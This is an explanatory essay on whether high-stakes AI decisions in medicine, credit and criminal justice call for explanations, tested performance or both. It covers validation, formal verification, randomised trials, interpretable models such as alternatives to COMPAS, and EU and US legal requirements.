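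Other faults would affect only the diagnosis. The network might represent the brain well but have learned a false link between some feature and Alzheimer's disease. A shortcut could even help it pass the check. If the patient's date of birth were printed on the scan, the network could predict the age correctly without using the image of the brain. A hospital needs past patients with known diagnoses to measure how strongly the errors go together. Patil and Heinrichs suggest using such records to turn the extra predictions into a measure of confidence, so their proposal still requires correct diagnoses, but at an earlier stage.

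They also suggest adding a suspected source of bias, such as sex, as one of the extra predictions, which they think would make the system resistant to that bias. This seems at least as likely to make the system more susceptible, because a network that learns to predict sex has information about sex that it can use in the diagnosis. A better suggestion of theirs is to train the network so that an unwanted feature can't be predicted from its representation, and then check that attempts to predict it do no better than chance.

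Patil and Heinrichs did not test any of this. They say they do not know how to choose the extra predictions, which would differ between diseases. They also say that predictions with little in common with the main task could make the system less accurate at it.

Soundrarajan and colleagues built something similar for an AI agent that divides a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of service. A separate model predicts each user's service from their traffic, and the operator already knows the correct answer. The model was right 82% of the time on data from one agent and 91% on data from another. Unexpected errors could be a sign to the operator that traffic has changed. But a correct prediction is weak evidence that the agent divided the capacity well, because the model learned only to predict the service.

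### Testing before and after deployment

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want validation to become a central requirement for AI systems, before and after deployment. By validation they mean making sure outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. It doesn't require understanding the system, and it works for any system whose outputs someone can eventually compare with the facts.

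Before deployment, a test like the audit of 400 payments can establish a range for the error rate on cases like those in the sample. Testing after deployment can reveal that the rate has changed. Suppose a bank has measured an error rate of 5% and keeps checking 400 random payments each month. It should expect about 20 errors a month, and might decide to investigate the detector if it finds 30 or more. If the error rate is still 5%, the bank will find that many by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate has doubled to 10%, there is about a 96% chance that the bank will find 30 or more errors in the first month.

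A smaller change would be much harder to spot, and the bank would learn about any change only after investigators had established the facts, when the detector had already made its extra mistakes. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel write that validation "inherently ensures safety". This is too strong, because good results make a high error rate on similar cases unlikely but don't show whether the next output is right. They also acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how far they can assess validity in systems that change.

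### Stating what counts as correct

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines its goal as AI systems that are provably correct "with respect to mathematically-specified requirements". Somebody has to write those requirements, and a system can meet them all while doing something nobody wanted, which is known as the specification problem. For example, a sorting program that outputs 10, 10, 10 is correct if the specification requires only that the numbers be in order.

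A hidden assumption can make a proof meaningless. The statement "every payment that is both under €5 and over €10 is honest" is true, because there are no such payments. A kernel would accept a proof of it, though it is useless for detecting fraud. In a real specification, the contradictory conditions might be thousands of lines apart. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore begins by checking whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden extra assumptions. This check is manageable because mathematicians agree on what the conjecture means.

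Software rarely has such a clear specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude write a formal version of one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, agree that the bugs were real but argue that the exercise could not show that the code was correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove.

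The specification may also not cover the code that fails. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over a decade of work on verified cryptographic software, bugs repeatedly turned up in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to other programs, while large verified parts stayed free of bugs. Developers and users often found these bugs by ordinary testing and reading the code.

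Validation has the same problem when its labels record something other than the truth, as when a bank counts every disputed payment as fraud. Cryptographic proof of which model ran avoids the problem only because its specification is the model itself, so it guarantees that the output came from that model but not that the output is correct.

The problem grows as an answer depends less on formal rules and more on events in the world:

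| Output | What would make it right | Possible certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | It follows from the stated assumptions | A proof that a kernel can check |
| "This maze has a way through" | An open path exists | The path |
| A sepsis alert | The patient has sepsis or soon will | Test results, for sepsis already present |
| "This defendant will reoffend" | A future crime | None when the judge decides |

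In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delaying treatment can be fatal. Suppose an alert warns that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Signs of infection and failing kidneys might convince a doctor that the patient already has it, but no measurement taken now can prove that she will have it in six hours. If the doctor gives her antibiotics and she stays well, nobody can tell from her case alone whether the alert was a false alarm or saved her life. A hospital can compare many patients, but it has to decide how to count those whom doctors treated because of the alert.

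Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets people check the answer, but this offers little to a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A list of earlier convictions may be accurate and relevant, but it can't show what he will do next year. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, just as nobody learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. If she releases him, the court will learn only about crimes that lead to an arrest, and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally closely.

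The forecast might also be a probability, such as a 30% chance of reoffending, which no single outcome can prove right or wrong. Researchers can test whether such forecasts are calibrated by comparing them with later arrests. They can also prove that changing a defendant's recorded race never changes his score, and a cryptographic proof can show that the court used the approved model. But a model can pass all three checks and still predict arrests instead of crimes, or use a defendant's postcode as a stand-in for his race. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* ends with open questions, including how to certify machine-learning models when the specification is imprecise or incomplete.

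## Whether high-stakes decisions call for explanations, tested performance or both

A judge who receives a system's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend cannot check it before she rules, but she can ask how often such forecasts have turned out right, or why the system made this one. People disagree about which question matters more, and whether a good answer to one makes up for having no answer to the other.

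### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already accepts decisions nobody can explain. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace there. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, long before anyone understood how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because their theory predicted this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

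Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that London's conclusion is partly moral. A less accurate system leaves more diseases undiagnosed and sends more healthy people for tests. London thinks doctors should not accept those harms for the sake of an explanation where they do not understand the causes well anyway.

The best objection is that drugs and algorithms differ in ways that matter for testing. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged algorithm can go out of date. Suppose one learns that cancers are more severe in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm may keep overstating the danger there, and patients may have surgery they do not need. This would be hard to notice,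 because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success.

A defender of testing can reply that a hospital could freeze the algorithm and keep monitoring it. Drugs such as antibiotics also need monitoring, because they lose their effect as bacteria evolve. This preserves the analogy with drugs, but hospitals would have to keep testing the algorithm's performance instead of testing it only once.

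### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the case for testing on a philosophical view they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an output if the process behind it usually gives trustworthy results, even if no human can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result does not depend on the model's simplifications, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Buijsman notes that expert judgement would rule out a system that scores criminality from photographs of faces, even if it did well on a test, because experts know that facial structure does not reliably indicate crime.

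Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining an opaque model with a second program only moves the problem, since people then need a reason to trust the second program. This is a good argument against taking a heat map on trust, but researchers can test explanation methods too. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned explanations into predictors by adding up the effects each explanation assigned to the features, then compared the results with the model's outputs on new cases. Predictors built from SHAP values reproduced about 80% of the variation in the outputs. When the researchers scrambled the effects, the predictors did worse than a constant guess. A reliabilist could therefore trust an explanation method to the extent that it passes such tests.

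Durán and Jongsma do not think an algorithm's reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first and can accept the algorithm's finding. The choice depends on whether the risk of waiting or the risk of side effects is more acceptable.

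Véliz and colleagues reply that an opaque system can make value judgements without anyone noticing. A recommendation of chemotherapy, for example, may reflect a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find out. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should offer a ranked list of suitable treatments, with their risks, so that patients can choose. That would help, provided the system also states what it ranks them by. A patient who cares most about avoiding pain needs to know if the list is ordered by expected survival.

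### The case for moving beyond explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar view of medical AI in 2021, calling it a "false hope" that current methods could explain individual outputs to doctors and patients. A heat map may mark part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess which feature there affected the model's output, and she may well assume it was the one she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation across many different populations instead.

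*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help people understand what a system does, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. The experiments with clinicians give this limited support, since heat maps restored little of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used a biased model. But an average result for one kind of explanation doesn't rule out that other kinds would help more.

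Afroogh and colleagues propose a more complete change of direction, in which qualified experts would set protocols for comparing a system's predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. They call this verification, although comparing predictions with outcomes is usually called validation. They also support designing systems for particular groups of users, and technical research on models that is not presented as explaining the world.

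Part of their evidence is a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021. Most offered shallow explanations. Explanations that adapt as the user interacts with the system contributed most to understanding but were the most underused. This is fair criticism of what the field has built, but it could equally be a reason to build more explanations that adapt in this way.

Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, as does Ghassemi. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks, says that explanations should help people audit and monitor systems. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a study of 20 organisations where engineers and researchers used explanations mainly as a "sanity check" and to find spurious correlations, and rarely showed them to the people affected.

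Certification would not remove the need for explanations. If a bank's monthly audit finds 45 errors instead of the usual 20, the bank knows that its detector has got worse but not why. An explanation can suggest a cause for engineers to test, as it did with the text on chest X-rays.

### What a trial of an unlabelled system would measure

The comparison with drugs is useful for systems trained without labels, because a drug trial doesn't require a set of right answers. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative, then compare the two groups' outcomes. A bank could likewise randomly assign payments to its old fraud detector or a new one trained without labels, then compare how much fraud each misses and how many honest payments each blocks.

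Suppose fraud gets past the old detector in 0.015% of payments, and the bank wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new one halves that rate. For rare events, the number of payments needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance test. This gives about 314,000 payments per group, if the payments are independent. A large bank could process that many quickly, but it would have to wait for cardholders to report the frauds.

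The bank doesn't need to find every fraud, as long as cardholders notice the same share of frauds in both groups. The comparison could mislead if the new detector mostly missed small frauds that cardholders overlook. The bank would also have to contact customers to find out which blocked payments were legitimate.

Trials are much harder when the outcome comes late. If a court wants to know whether a forecast reduces reoffending over two years, the trial takes more than two years, and the law, policing or the forecasting system may change in the meantime. Researchers can measure an earlier stand-in, such as a blood marker instead of survival, but the marker may improve when survival does not. In *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), Genin and Grote describe concerns that studies of medical AI relied on such stand-ins and mostly used old data outside clinics. Only a handful of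 randomised trials of medical AI existed then. There have been more since, but many systems that people defend by comparing them with drugs have never been tested the way drugs are.

When a system invents new categories, a trial can measure whether using them helps patients, but not whether they are accurate, because no one knows which category is right for a patient. Researchers could randomly assign people with depression to two equal groups, choosing treatments by biotype in one and as usual in the other. They would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who improve.

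A good result would justify using the biotypes to choose treatments. A third group, treated according to the continuous brain scores behind the biotypes, would show whether sorting patients into four biotypes adds anything beyond the scores.

London argues that regulators should limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, just as they approve drugs for particular illnesses. For clustering, this means a trial can begin only once someone has proposed a use for the clusters. For example, a bank that has found three groups of customers has nothing to test until it plans to treat the groups differently.

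### Using a model that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models simple enough to understand for high-stakes decisions, which usually removes the need to choose between explaining an opaque model and merely testing it. A simple model's calculation is its explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent how the model works. A separate explanation that agrees with an opaque model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when.

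Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal record, which could have made race appear to have a separate effect in the simpler model. Because the company keeps its formula secret, outsiders cannot easily determine who is right.

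COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If a clerk enters each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

Not every mistake would change a COMPAS score, but Rudin notes that typing errors have sometimes affected bail decisions. A model with three short rules, based mainly on age and past crimes, is about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge could check its inputs in a minute and see that it ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, though Rudin suspects many judges do not know that.

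Rudin calls it a myth that simple models make more mistakes, at least for data in which each feature has a clear meaning. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds an example from credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac. Additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results, outperformed black boxes there, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot. Such cases are also to be expected in theory, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

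Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest that simpler models can still be less accurate. On average across the study's real data sets, four kinds of black box had a 91.7% chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, compared with 90.0% for an additive model. The additive model put about a fifth more pairs in the wrong order (10.0% against 8.3%), which could matter a great deal in a cancer clinic. But it could not account for interactions between features, and the comparison did not include the repeated data cleaning that Rudin considers essential.

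Buijsman cites several other studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It makes sense for a bank with ordinary tables of data to build both a simple model and a complex one and compare them, because the size of the loss in accuracy varies by problem. Simple models are rarely a serious alternative for photographs and long texts. Rudin argues that developers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but a person still cannot follow their whole calculation.

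Readable models can add to testing by exposing misleading patterns in the data. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that their pneumonia data linked asthma with a lower risk of death. The link arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. The researchers preferred a readable model to a more accurate neural network because doctors could see this pattern and correct it.

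London disputes the lesson. He argues, correctly, that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. A trial of that use might have exposed the problem, but only by seriously harming some patients. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed it, because the test patients had received the same extra care. A doctor reading the model could notice the problem in advance, but only because she already knew that asthma is dangerous.

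### Reasons owed to the person affected

Buijsman distinguishes two kinds of argument for explanation: outcome-based arguments that explanations lead to better decisions, and procedural arguments that people are owed an explanation even if it changes no outcome.

The outcome-based argument is that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. In one study that Buijsman describes, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time without help. With advice from a system that was 86% accurate, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, of 181 professional recruiters assessing job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

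These studies show that a system's accuracy alone is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would fix the problem. Like Fok and Weld, Buijsman puts most hope in explanations that make an answer easier to check. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions overall, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain.

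A procedural argument for explanations does not depend on those results. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. She can correct a wrong income figure once she sees her data, but if she thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from correct data, she needs to know its reasoning to argue against it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to plan around the rules and to challenge mistakes afterwards. Seth Lazar argues that institutions using AI hold power over people, and that this power is legitimate only if the institutions can justify how they use it.

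*"Just" accuracy?* applies this to medicine, London's own field. It grants that doctors cannot always explain how a treatment works, but argues that procedural fairness requires an explanation when scarce medical resources are allocated. A patient who loses an intensive care bed to someone else can reasonably ask why, whereas a patient who receives lithium mainly wants it to work.

Critics reply that this holds machines to a higher standard than people, who often invent their reasons after deciding. Buijsman answers that others can still examine a stated reason, whatever its origin. A stated reason also commits the institution. If a bank says it refused an applicant because her income was below €2,000 a month, it must justify accepting a similar applicant who earns less.

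Another reply is that institutions could publish a system's purpose, error rates and biases instead of explaining each output. Buijsman thinks this lets people object to the system as a whole but not to a particular decision. Objecting to the whole system can still be effective. Brookings gives the example of students in England who learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The students understood the method well enough to see what was wrong with it, and they protested.

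Buijsman's own solution is to require an explanation of the decision instead of the AI system. Opaque systems can then help at other stages:

- An AI system for suspected sepsis proposes tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor explains the diagnosis by the results.
- A health insurer lets a system pay claims that it scores highly. Employees examine the rest without AI advice, and explain any refusal themselves.
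- In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently. Either could send a patient for further tests, which then determined the diagnosis.

This is the most practical proposal in the dispute, but it still leaves some decisions unexplained. If only the AI system flags a scan, a woman goes through worrying tests and no one can tell her why. The insurer's employees may be more suspicious of the claims they receive because they know the system did not approve them. A bank often has to block a suspicious payment within seconds, before an analyst could reach an independent view. An analyst can review the block soon afterwards, but the customer may already have left the shop without her purchases.

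### What the law asks for

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too weak. EU data protection law entitles people facing such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the customer's case (C-203/22) that this means a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

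The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation more than a feature attribution, which may not show what would change the result. Günther and colleagues also cite research that found local post-hoc explanations were not enough to contest an algorithm's decision.

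The EU's AI Act deals with explanation and performance in separate articles. It lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the businesses using them can interpret the outputs. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions. Under Article 86, someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask the business to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Like Buijsman's proposal, this explanation concerns the decision more than the model's internal workings. The credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so these three requirements may not apply to a bank's fraud detector.

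Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 15, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The original date may no longer apply, so it is worth checking against the amended text.

US law has required reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that her score was too low. The official commentary requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored, and accepts two ways of choosing the main ones. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all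 applicants. The two can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Years at address | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Her biggest shortfall is 10 points for payment history when she is compared with people who only just passed, and 12 points for income when she is compared with all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, so the rules have in effect long allowed a kind of feature attribution. The calculation is exact here because the model is interpretable.

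A lender using an opaque model has to show that the attribution identifies the right factors. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. It warned that lenders must be able to validate any post-hoc explanations they use, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

| Rule | Requires a reason? | Requires evidence of performance? | Would a post-hoc attribution be enough? |
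|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, C-203/22 | Yes | Not under this right | Doubtful by itself |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Information for the business using the system | Yes | No, though it may help the business interpret outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | Probably not, as it leaves out the system's role in the decision |
| US credit refusals | Yes | Only for some practices, such as scoring an applicant's age | Possibly, if it names the factors actually used |

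Other rules may require testing where these do not. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel cite Federal Reserve guidance that calls for banks to test and validate their models. They prefer validation but would also require developers to invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable and the benefit to fairness or oversight is large.

Criminal defendants in the United States can have a weaker claim to an explanation than people applying for credit. Brookings cites Loomis v. Wisconsin, in which a defendant challenged the use of a COMPAS score at his sentencing. The court ruled that using the score did not violate due process, even though the company that produced it had kept its method of calculation secret.
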